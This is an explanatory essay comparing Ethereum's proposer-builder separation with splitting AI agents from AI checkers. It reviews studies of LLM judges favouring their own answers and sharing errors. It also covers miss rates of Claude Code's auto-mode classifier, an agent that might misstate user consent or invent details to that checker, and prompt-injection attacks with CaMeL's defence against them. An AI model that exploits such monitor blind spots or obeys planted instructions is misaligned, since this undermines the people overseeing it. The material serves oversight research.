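Refunds to traders reduce the builders' real share, and one user's mistaken trade alone left Titan with $34 million. Still, earlier research would predict a decline. *Boost+* (2026), a proposal for a different block market, cites several studies that link exclusive order flow to lower profits for proposers.

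Validators' total daily income from MEV-Boost has also fallen. Coin Metrics' *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* attributes the fall to improvements in the network, and adds that more users now send transactions privately to avoid attacks. In 2026, only Titan and BuilderNet had produced blocks that earned validators more than 500 ETH in a single day.

Separation has therefore done much of what Buterin wanted for small proposers, who need no trading skill to get the same bids as a large pool. But a few builders have gained most of the control over what goes into blocks, which matters most to users whose transactions someone wants to keep out.

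### Sanctions and delayed transactions

PBS was also supposed to make censorship harder. The reasoning was that nobody can pressure proposers to leave out particular transactions if proposers can't see a block's contents.

In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from. Four of the eleven relays that Heimbach and colleagues studied, including the one run by Flashbots, announced they would refuse blocks containing transactions that broke US sanctions.

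Heimbach and colleagues found that self-built blocks were about twice as likely as bought blocks to contain a payment to or from one of 134 sanctioned addresses. Hiding the contents of bought blocks from proposers didn't prevent censorship, because the relays could still see them. Anyone who wanted to censor a transaction now had to persuade a handful of relays instead of thousands of proposers.

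At first, the filtering relays supplied more than 80% of bought blocks. By the end of March 2023, that had fallen to about 45%, as Flashbots' relay lost market share to relays that didn't filter.

The filters also missed some prohibited transactions at every relay that promised to follow the sanctions, though these relays let through far fewer than relays that made no such promise. Prohibited transactions appeared in 0.21% of blocks from Flashbots' relay and in more than 14% of blocks from Manifold, which didn't filter. Many got through after the Treasury changed its list. On 1 May 2023, Flashbots' relay still wasn't blocking addresses that the Treasury had added on 1 February.

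Filtering mostly caused delays. Heimbach and colleagues cite a study by Yang and others in which sanctioned transactions waited 68% longer than ordinary ones in the first months after the Merge. According to Wang and colleagues, a study by Wahrstätter and others found an average delay of 85%. If 45% of blocks exclude a transaction, it waits 1.8 slots on average instead of one, and the chance that ten blocks in a row exclude it is about 0.03%.

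Filtering has since become less important for several reasons. It costs money, because a relay that rejects some transactions has less valuable blocks to offer. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, an analysis on Flashbots' forum, notes that Ultrasound, the relay with the largest market share, doesn't filter. The US Treasury also removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

Zelcore, a cryptocurrency wallet company, reported that three of the seven major relays were still filtering in April 2026. Its article also lists rsync-builder among the market leaders, though that builder had closed months earlier, so its numbers may be unreliable.

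Builders can also leave transactions out, and there are now few builders. At the June 2026 market shares, a transaction that the three largest builders all refused would wait about 25 slots on average, or five minutes, for a block from another builder. That delay could be too long for a trader who needs to repay a loan before a price falls further.

### How inclusion lists would work

Ethereum's researchers have proposed a remedy called fork-choice enforced inclusion lists, or FOCIL, which EIP-7805 describes. The fork choice is the rule that validators use to decide which block to build on. FOCIL adds a condition to that rule:

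1. For each slot, the network randomly picks 16 validators to serve on a committee.
2. Each member looks at the mempool and broadcasts a signed list of transactions that are waiting there. A list can hold 8 kilobytes, enough for about 70 simple payments.
3. The builder collects the lists and has to include their transactions, though it can put them anywhere in the block.
4. Attesters remember the lists that reached them before a deadline and compare them with the block. If a listed transaction is missing, they don't vote for the block, so it will normally drop off the chain. They make exceptions if the block was full or if the transaction could no longer go through, for instance because the sender had already spent the money.

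A transaction needs only one of the 16 members to list it. Even if 90% of validators refused to list a certain transaction, at least one member would be willing to list it in 81% of slots. The attesters matter more, because the lists are enforced only if most attesters apply the rule.

A builder could try to get around FOCIL by filling its blocks with its own transactions, but this would quickly become expensive. The builder would have to pay Ethereum's minimum fee on all of these transactions, and that fee rises by 12.5% after each completely full block. Ten full blocks in a row would more than triple it.

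FOCIL lets validators regain some of the control they lost under PBS, without needing any trading skill. It doesn't help with attacks that depend on transaction order, and it does little for transactions that never enter the public mempool.

The legal objection has caused the most argument. A validator worried about sanctions can leave a transaction off its own list, but as an attester it would have to insist that builders include whatever other committee members had listed. Critics say this would make validators enforce the inclusion of sanctioned transactions that they now only passively accept. Others object that committee members are unpaid for this work and so have little reason to resist a bribe. The lists also add traffic and another set of deadlines to a slot that EIP-7732 already makes more complicated.

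When developers scheduled EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam, they marked FOCIL only for consideration, according to EtherWorld's *EIP-7732 (ePBS) Selected as Glamsterdam Headliner*. FOCIL now has a provisional place in Hegotá, the following upgrade. Until FOCIL takes effect, builders can leave out any transaction they like.

### When relays didn't check

Heimbach and colleagues also compared what relays promised proposers with what the proposers received. Overall, proposers received 98.7% of the promised money, and 0.86% of blocks paid less than promised, but two relays did much worse.

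The Manifold relay delivered only 20% of what it had promised. On 15 October 2022, a builder noticed that the relay wasn't checking the payments in the blocks it received. The builder began declaring payments it didn't intend to make, and Manifold passed the false figures on to proposers, who accepted 184 of these blocks and received nothing for them.

Eden, the other relay, delivered 94% of the value it had promised proposers, and almost all of the shortfall came from one block. Eden had told the proposer that the block would pay 278.29 ETH, but it paid 0.16 ETH.

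On 10 November 2022, a builder sent blocks with the wrong timestamps. Proposers signed them, and the rest of the network rejected them. Many proposers went back to building their own blocks that day, which explains the one sharp dip in MEV-Boost's share. The fault did little lasting harm because other nodes check timestamps themselves and proposers could still build without a relay.

Nobody else on the network checked whether Manifold's blocks paid what the builder had declared, because Ethereum's rules did not cover the promised payment. EIP-7732 would fix this particular problem by taking the payment from the builder's deposit.

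### The April 2023 theft

The worst failure, on 3 April 2023, cost traders about $25 million. A proposer tricked a relay into revealing a block before the proposer had made a usable commitment.

The victims ran sandwich bots. The attacker sent out trades in little-used tokens as bait, and the bots planned to sandwich these trades by buying large amounts of the same tokens. They sent their plans to builders as bundles, on the understanding that each bundle would go into a block whole and in the right order, or not at all.

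When the attacker's validator had its turn to propose, it signed the header it received but filled other parts of the blinded block with zeros, which made the block invalid. The relay verified the signature and released the payload. It also tried to publish the block, but other nodes rejected it. This left the slot without a valid block, and the attacker could now read the bots' trades.

The attacker built a new block from those transactions and kept the bots' purchases, which had driven up the price of the tokens. It replaced the bait with sales of its own tokens at the higher price. The bots ended up with tokens that hardly anybody wanted.

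The hash had worked, since nobody had changed the builder's block. The error was that the relay revealed the block once it had the proposer's signature, even though a signature on an invalid block commits the proposer to nothing. The attacker lost part of its stake for signing two blocks for one slot, but even the full 32 ETH was worth less than $60,000 at the time.

Relay operators quickly changed the procedure so that a relay gives the proposer a block only after successfully publishing it. A proposer could still sign a valid header, receive the payload and try to spread a rival block faster than the original. To make this harder, relays began to wait briefly before handing over the payload and to refuse requests that came late in the slot. The newer version of MEV-Boost goes further, as the relay never sends the payload to the proposer.

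In May 2024, US prosecutors charged the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno with wire fraud and with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. At their trial in New York in autumn 2025, the prosecution argued that the brothers had deceived the relay and the traders. The defence argued that they had outwitted predatory bots in a market with no rule against it. The jurors couldn't agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. Prosecutors then asked for a second trial.

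The mistrial left open whether the brothers' conduct was fraud. It also showed that settling such a question in court is much harder than changing the order of two steps in a relay's software.

### Recent faults and tests

A builder can fail without being dishonest. On 9 December 2025, Ethereum changed its limits on blobs. According to BuilderNet's incident report, its software lacked an update it needed to calculate blob fees under the new rules. For about 55 minutes, BuilderNet produced invalid blocks, which the network rejected, and landed only three valid ones. Automatic alerts notified engineers within minutes. BuilderNet made roughly a quarter of all blocks at the time, and all its operators rely on the same software, so one missing update disabled a large part of the market.

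Developers have been looking for similar faults in ePBS before it reaches the main network. At a meeting in Svalbard in spring 2026, teams tested their programs against one another under bad network conditions. Sigma Prime's *Soldøgn Interop Recap* reports that they found the same fault in every team's software, even though independent teams had written the programs. Because of it, instructions from a payload to the staking system could invalidate a validator's own request to leave.

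The upgrade has run on the Sepolia test network since October. Maldonado (2026, *Glamsterdam ensaya bloques de 200M y los mercados toman nota*) reports that after a week, blocks there were 26% to 46% full under a much higher size limit. Finality, the process that makes blocks practically irreversible, was at 99.97%.

These results are encouraging for the software, but only the main network can show how often builders will withhold payloads. ETH on Sepolia is worthless, so a builder there never has a losing trade to escape. *An MEV Perspective on Glamsterdam*, a post on Flashbots' forum, predicts that removing relays will probably be good for the market overall, but that ePBS may significantly increase the number of empty blocks. Proposers may tolerate this, it adds, if builders share the gains with them.

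### Firms respond to money

Nearly everything in these records happened because somebody stood to gain or lose money. Traders left BuilderNet when it served them badly, and relays that filtered transactions had less valuable blocks to sell. The builder exploited Manifold because it could win auctions by reporting false figures.

Builders and proposers have their own money at stake, unlike an AI generator, so their behavior since 2022 is weak evidence about how an AI system would behave in a similar arrangement.

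The records also contain little about judging quality, because Ethereum's nodes only apply exact rules. BloXroute's "ethical" relay tried to go further and promised to filter out sandwich attacks, but Heimbach and colleagues found 2,002 of them in its blocks.

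## Experiments on blind and independent checkers

AI checkers usually have to judge quality, which Ethereum's nodes never do, so the evidence must come from tests of AI models. In most of these tests, a large language model scores or ranks other models' answers, and researchers vary the information it receives about each answer's source.

### Hiding the author's name

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* tested the simplest kind of blinding, which is hiding the author's name. Three models answered 58 questions, half factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven models then scored the stored answers twice, once without names and once with the name of the model that wrote each answer. No model scored its own answers. The text stayed the same, so any change in a judge's scores came from the name or from chance.

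The table gives the most striking results. A positive change means the judge gave higher scores when it saw the name. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if names made no difference.

| Questions | Judge | Author | Change in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, all 29 | Qwen3 32B | GPT OSS 120B | +1.41 | 0.031 |
| Factual, hard reasoning only | Qwen3 32B | GPT OSS 120B | +2.40 | 0.055 |
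| Political | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT OSS 120B | +1.56 | 0.003 |
| Political, on the chip war only | GLM 5.1 | Sarvam M | +7.00 | 0.025 |
| Political, on the chip war only | Qwen3 32B | Sarvam M | +5.20 | 0.043 |
| Preferences | GPT OSS 120B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | +4.27 | 0.043 |

The study concludes that names matter little on factual questions and more on politically sensitive ones, but the sample is too small to establish this. It tested 18 pairs of judge and author on each half of the question set, for a total of 36 comparisons. Three of these had a p-value below 0.05. If names had no effect and the comparisons were independent, three or more would still fall below 0.05 about 27% of the time. None of the 36 passes the usual correction for running that many tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0014. Dividing the questions into smaller groups, as in most rows of the table, makes chance findings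 even more likely.

The study also cannot show that names are harmless on factual questions. GLM 5.1 raised its factual scores for GPT OSS by 3.10 points, more than twice the change in the table's first row, but its scores varied so much that the p-value was 0.38.

The size of the changes is also hard to interpret, because the paper's description of its method doesn't give the maximum score. Its formula subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, so a rise would come out negative, but the text consistently describes positive numbers as rises. As a pilot, the study gives a reason to run a larger test on political questions.

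The researchers also built their commit-and-reveal protocol, which fixes scores before names are revealed, but didn't use it to collect these scores. They ran the scoring by hand on a website and demonstrated the protocol separately on a test blockchain. The protocol's hash proves that a judge fixed its score before the official reveal, but can't prove that the judge was blind to the author's identity, because whoever runs the judge could have disclosed it privately.

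*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested on a larger scale whether hiding names reduces models' bias toward their own answers. Eight models from four developers answered 620 medical questions from practising US doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question with the names hidden. For 200 of the questions, the models ranked the answers again with the names shown. Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.24 places higher than the other judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15 places higher when names were shown, so hiding the names did not reduce the bias.

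A different label had a clearer effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, then scored the sets on a seven-point scale. The researchers labelled each set as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of its true source. Sets labelled as the model's own scored 0.43 points higher, and the true source made no difference. When the researchers repeated this with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the model's own added 0.20 points to its overall score on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered its feasibility score.

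Judges in the medical study saw model names instead of the words "your own", and they compared eight answers side by side. Either difference might explain why the labels had so little effect. A company loses nothing by leaving such labels off, but it shouldn't expect this to make a model neutral about its own work.

### Favouring their own answers

In an influential early test, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to choose between news summaries, one of which the judging model had written. For any two of these models, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's added up to more than 100%, which can't happen if both apply the same standard.

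GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it grew as their recognition improved. Swapping the labels on the summaries reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of two news collections, but had no clear effect on the other. The judges were also unreliable because their choices depended on the order of the summaries. When the researchers swapped the order, Llama 2 changed its choice 89% of the time and GPT-4 changed its choice 25% of the time.

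A model that writes the best answers should rate them highest when it acts as judge, so later studies tried to separate favouritism from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with trusted "gold" judgements of the same answers, and counts only the difference as bias.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a better one 40% of the time, and prefers an equally capable model's wrong answer 36% of the time. The judge may make these shared errors because it finds the question hard, so favouritism would explain only the 4-point difference. Using this method, Chae and colleagues attributed almost 90% of apparent self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing answers.

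Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Their main measure for each answer is

D = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the author's own model).

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and its author ranks it third, D is 2. An answer's excellence alone doesn't raise D, because the other judges will also have ranked it highly.

| Model | Average place, all judges | How often it ranked its own answer above a rival's | Average D |
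|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | +0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer above its rivals', but the other judges mostly agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol was close to average, yet it ranked itself nearly three places higher than the other judges did. The smaller Qwen model doesn't appear to favor itself if you count only its wins, but it also rated its own answers more highly than the other judges did.

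Asking for an overall ranking without scoring criteria left the bias about the same, at 1.26 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that judges disagree about the same answer but not which judge is right. Correlated errors could make a model appear to prefer its own answers even if it doesn't favour them. For example, a model that wrongly classes a drug as safe in pregnancy may say so in its answer and then mark that answer as correct. Hiding the author's name can't remove this kind of error.

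Chae and colleagues' story task had no facts to get wrong and no prose style to recognise. When the sets had no labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores. But the models that chose well got high scores from nearly all the judges. After the researchers adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost every set the same scores, the remaining preference was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale.

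They take this as evidence against the idea that judges favour whatever is familiar, because each model's choices were distinctive. A simple program could tell which model had chosen a set about half the time, compared with a tenth by chance. Judges might still favour familiar prose, which the task deliberately excluded.

### Checkers from the generator's own family

The medical study doesn't show whether a company can avoid self-preference by having a different model from the same developer do the checking. Judges in the study ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher on average than outside judges did, but that average includes judges ranking their own answers.

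In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated the family effect by having no judge score its own answers. They used Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, four families of open-weight models. Judges from all four compared the families' answers to 194 prompts, in every pairing and in both orders, making 9,312 judgements.

When the researchers compared how different judges rated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi judges each showed a bias of 7.6 percentage points toward their own family. For example, Yi's answers won 49.7% of the time with a Yi judge and 42.1% of the time with the others. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for everyone else's is misleading because the answers differ in quality. By that measure, Qwen appears biased by 16 points and Yi appears neutral, but Qwen wrote the strongest answers in the test and Yi the weakest.

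The average effect over all four families was 6.7 points. It didn't shrink when the researchers took human verdicts into account on 248 of the comparisons, although the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled. The familiarity of the text seems to explain much of the effect. Each token (a word or part of one) was about twice as predictable to a judge when the answer came from its own family, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

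Answer order was an even bigger problem. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, so a company that switches to a judge from another model family should also have it compare each pair in both orders.

These experiments measure which answers judges prefer, but a company that wants to stop harmful actions needs to know how many faults a checker misses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that comes closer to measuring this. Judges marked written answers right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model, which was right only 41% of the time on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. It accepted 67% of the answers from a large Llama model, which was right 51% of the time on the multiple-choice versions.

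If the two models' written answers were about equally accurate, the judge let through at least 30 wrong answers out of every 100 from its own family, compared with at least 16 from the other. This is a good reason to try a checker from another family. But because both numbers are minimums from one example, chosen to introduce the problem, they don't reliably show how much safer the company would be.

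### How often models make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues found that the bias extends beyond families to any model that makes similar mistakes. They measure similarity with a score called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the given accuracy would pick the same answer if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions with four options. By chance, they would both be right 81% of the time and pick the same wrong answer another 0.3%, for a chance agreement of 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, κ is (0.9 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means that they always give the same answer. The full measure also uses how confident each model is in each option.

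When there are two options and the models are equally accurate, κ equals the correlation ρ used earlier to calculate how many bad proposals get past two checkers.

The study compared nine judges with 39 models on 8,707 questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. Adjusting for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Choosing a checker from another developer is therefore not enough if the two models have the same weaknesses.

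Models from different developers may well make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared more than 100 open-weight models and found that as models became more capable, their mistakes became more like those of other developers' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Sharing a developer or a basic design increased the overlap, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

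Some of this agreement has an innocent explanation. Kim and colleagues point out that one wrong answer may be closer to the truth than the others, so good models that miss the right answer tend to choose it. The cause makes little difference to a company that relies on both models, because they still make the same mistake.

Newer models still make correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. Even at a high effort setting, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the errors stayed correlated when the researchers used each vendor's more expensive models. Shared training is one possible reason. Another is that the human raters who made the answer key may have followed unwritten conventions, which every judge would miss.

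Adding judges and taking a vote doesn't fix a weakness that the judges share. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave a panel of three models 150 claims for which the dataset listed evidence on both sides. The panel could answer "conflicting", and its instructions explained at length when to do so, but it still picked a side on 28. One claim was that face masks cause a lack of oxygen. The evidence was against this for healthy people but less clear for lung patients who wear certain masks for a long time. The panel rejected the claim with an average confidence of 96%.

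When asked separately whether the evidence was mixed, two newer judges correctly answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side. Splitting the task into narrower questions reduced this error, but it also led judges to call some one-sided evidence mixed.

A company would ideally measure shared errors by running two checkers on the same known faults and counting how many both miss. For cases where nobody knows the right answers, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for contradictions instead. A model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, and if two models contradict themselves in the same places, they probably share an error. This method can't find a falsehood that both models consistently agree with, which is the most dangerous kind of error for a checker to share with a generator.

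### Keeping checkers from copying one another

A checker that repeats another's verdict adds nothing, even if the two have different weaknesses. The temptation to skip the check is strongest when checkers are strangers working for pay. Checking takes computing power, and most of the work is fine, so a checker who approves everything will usually be right.

*VeriLLM* is designed for such a network, in which some people run a language model and others verify that they ran it properly. Verification is cheap because a model writes an answer one token at a time but can process a finished answer in a single pass. The paper puts the computing cost at about 1% of producing the answer. The main steps are these:

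1. Each verifier runs its part of the model on the finished answer and publishes a hash of the internal numbers it gets.
2. The network then sends the verifiers the original operator's numbers. Each verifier compares them with its own and decides whether they match.
3. Each verifier publishes a hash of its yes-or-no verdict with random padding.
4. Once all the verdict hashes are in, a random draw selects some positions in the calculation. The verifiers reveal their verdicts and their numbers at those positions, and a program on the blockchain checks them against the hashes.

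A lazy verifier can't copy a verdict in the third step, because it sees only hashes. If it invented its numbers in the first step, the random draw will almost certainly expose it. It could try to repost another verifier's hash and copy the reveal later, but software can reject duplicate hashes, because random padding makes two honest verdict hashes practically certain to differ. Two verifiers can still share their work privately.

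The tests used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a network of ten machines. The researchers first measured how much honest results vary, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Of 3,584 internal numbers, 1,240 matched exactly between an Apple processor and an Nvidia one. Only 29 matched when the operator used a compressed version of the model, which is cheaper to run. Verifiers can therefore allow for rounding and still detect the substitution.

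The researchers then introduced four kinds of cheating: compressing the model, stopping early, forging the output, and verifying without doing the work. The system detected each more than 99.8% of the time, within three seconds on average. They also removed or weakened individual protections to measure what each contributed. Without unpredictable random selection, collusion succeeded 6.4 times as often. Without the hashes of the internal numbers, 17.2% of tampering went unnoticed. Inspecting 0.2% of positions instead of 1% raised the rate of missed cheating from below 0.01% to 1.6%. The paper gives two figures for the overhead of verification, 3.5% of the total response time and an average of 0.78%.

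These results are of limited use to a company because they concern whether the right model ran, not whether its answer was correct. An AI reviewer that judges the quality of a code change has no internal numbers to compare with a reference, so a hidden verdict wouldn't prove that it had done any work. The company could also ask each reviewer to commit to something checkable, such as a test that makes the code fail.

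### Who chooses the checker

A checker may also do the work properly but misreport what it found, especially if its income depends on the party it checks. The best experiment on this involves people rather than AI. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to be audited regularly, and they chose and paid their own auditors.

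The trial covered 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories then reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters cut the most. The auditors already knew how to measure smoke, so the improvement came from changing their incentives. The trial changed several things together, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved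 without the central fund or the repeat measurements.

American lawmakers now face a similar choice about AI. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals for governments to license private organisations to audit AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations, which would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which the state may approve up to five of them, and their certificates would help developers in court but not fully protect them from liability. A Californian bill, SB 813, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed this session.

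Supporters argue that private auditors understand the technology better than government agencies do, and that competition will keep their standards up to date. According to the essay, however, developers would typically choose and pay their auditors, so competition could favor auditors that find fewer problems, as happened in Gujarat.

The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has reason to assess risks carefully. But that incentive is weaker for the worst disasters, because an insurer pays nothing beyond the policy's limit.

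Another solution, based on the Gujarat trial, is to keep private auditors but stop developers from choosing them. Connecticut could assign its approved organisations at random and pay them from a common fund that developers pay into. The trial's repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because a second engineer can put a probe into the same chimney, whereas experts don't agree on how to measure many of the risks of an AI model. Re-checks would work best for specific claims that another team can reproduce, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request.

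The same conflict can arise inside a company when the team that builds an AI agent also chooses the model that reviews the agent's actions. The team may be tempted to replace a reviewer that rejects too many of them. The company could have a different team choose the reviewer and re-examine a random sample of its verdicts, including approvals.

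## AI systems that already separate proposing from checking

Anthropic builds the coding agent Claude Code and also chooses the model that reviews its actions. Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic introduced the reviewer because users accepted nearly all of these requests (93%, according to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

### What auto mode hides from its checker

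In auto mode, a language model used as a classifier makes most of the decisions about whether an action may go ahead. Claude proposes the actions, and the classifier checks and authorises them.

Claude Code lets file reads and edits inside a project skip the classifier, because reading changes nothing and users can undo the edits. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same material and decides. Companies can also set fixed rules that block certain commands before they reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, nothing can override these rules.

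The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Software removes everything the agent says about its commands, as well as the commands' results, such as web pages and file contents. Anthropic removes the explanations because the agent might wrongly argue that the user had already agreed to something, and the results because they may contain text that strangers wrote to mislead an AI model.

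Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it was given the explanations and results, it got worse at catching actions that went further than the user wanted. When it was given only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

Blinding the classifier deprives it of context. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job, the agent might look up the running jobs and cancel number 4417. The classifier sees that number but not the list it came from, so it can't tell whether the agent found the job or made the number up. Anthropic accepted this limitation, but has since given the classifier some facts directly, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes to code, so that those facts don't depend on the agent's account of them.

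Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show what each stage contributes:

| Test | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands from Anthropic staff, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real commands that exceeded the user's wishes, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In 500 ordinary commands, the first stage alone would raise about 42 false alarms, while the two stages together would raise two. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

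In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Hiding the agent's explanations can't prevent this mistake, because the ambiguity is in the user's words.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

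### Comparing the classifier with people

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the studies behind that decision.

In one experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

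The classifier had missed only six of the commands that testers refused, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Both missed 110, close to the roughly 100 expected if their errors were independent. The testers' mistakes differed enough from the classifier's for the testers to be useful as a second check, but the testers caught too few commands to add much.

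The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and they weren't working on their own code. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably read more carefully. People also pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of requests to run a single action. A company that wants a person's judgement will probably get more of it by asking about the plan.

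Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each one for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall.

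Two outside firms also tested the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of Apollo's findings to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier also caught about half of those it had previously missed.

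The other firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 attacks ten times each, using text planted in material that the agent would read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without checks, so auto mode had little to prevent. The results for Codex, OpenAI's agent, are more informative about automatic review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time without checks and 5.8% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer.

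Anthropic supplied both the agent and the checker in its own studies, and ran or commissioned all of them. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier doesn't remove the blind spots that related models may share, or a judge's bias towards its own model family. Giving the same commands to a classifier built on another developer's model would be a useful further test.

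### Planning before reading

Auto mode judges actions one at a time, after the agent has read whatever it came across. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a system called CaMeL that instead fixes the plan before the agent reads anything from outside. CaMeL is a defence against prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that an AI model mistakes for instructions.

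CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan and another read. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, gets Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder to that address.
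2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels its contents as untrusted.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, so it can't send anything itself. The address keeps the untrusted label because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies the user's rule for outgoing mail, for example that the recipient must be a known contact. If Bob's address is on the list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

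If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the inbox is not forwarded, because the planning model never reads the instruction and the program has no forwarding step. If the email gives a false address for Bob, the rule for outgoing mail applies to that address.

As on Ethereum, one party commits before it sees certain information, but in CaMeL that party is the generator.

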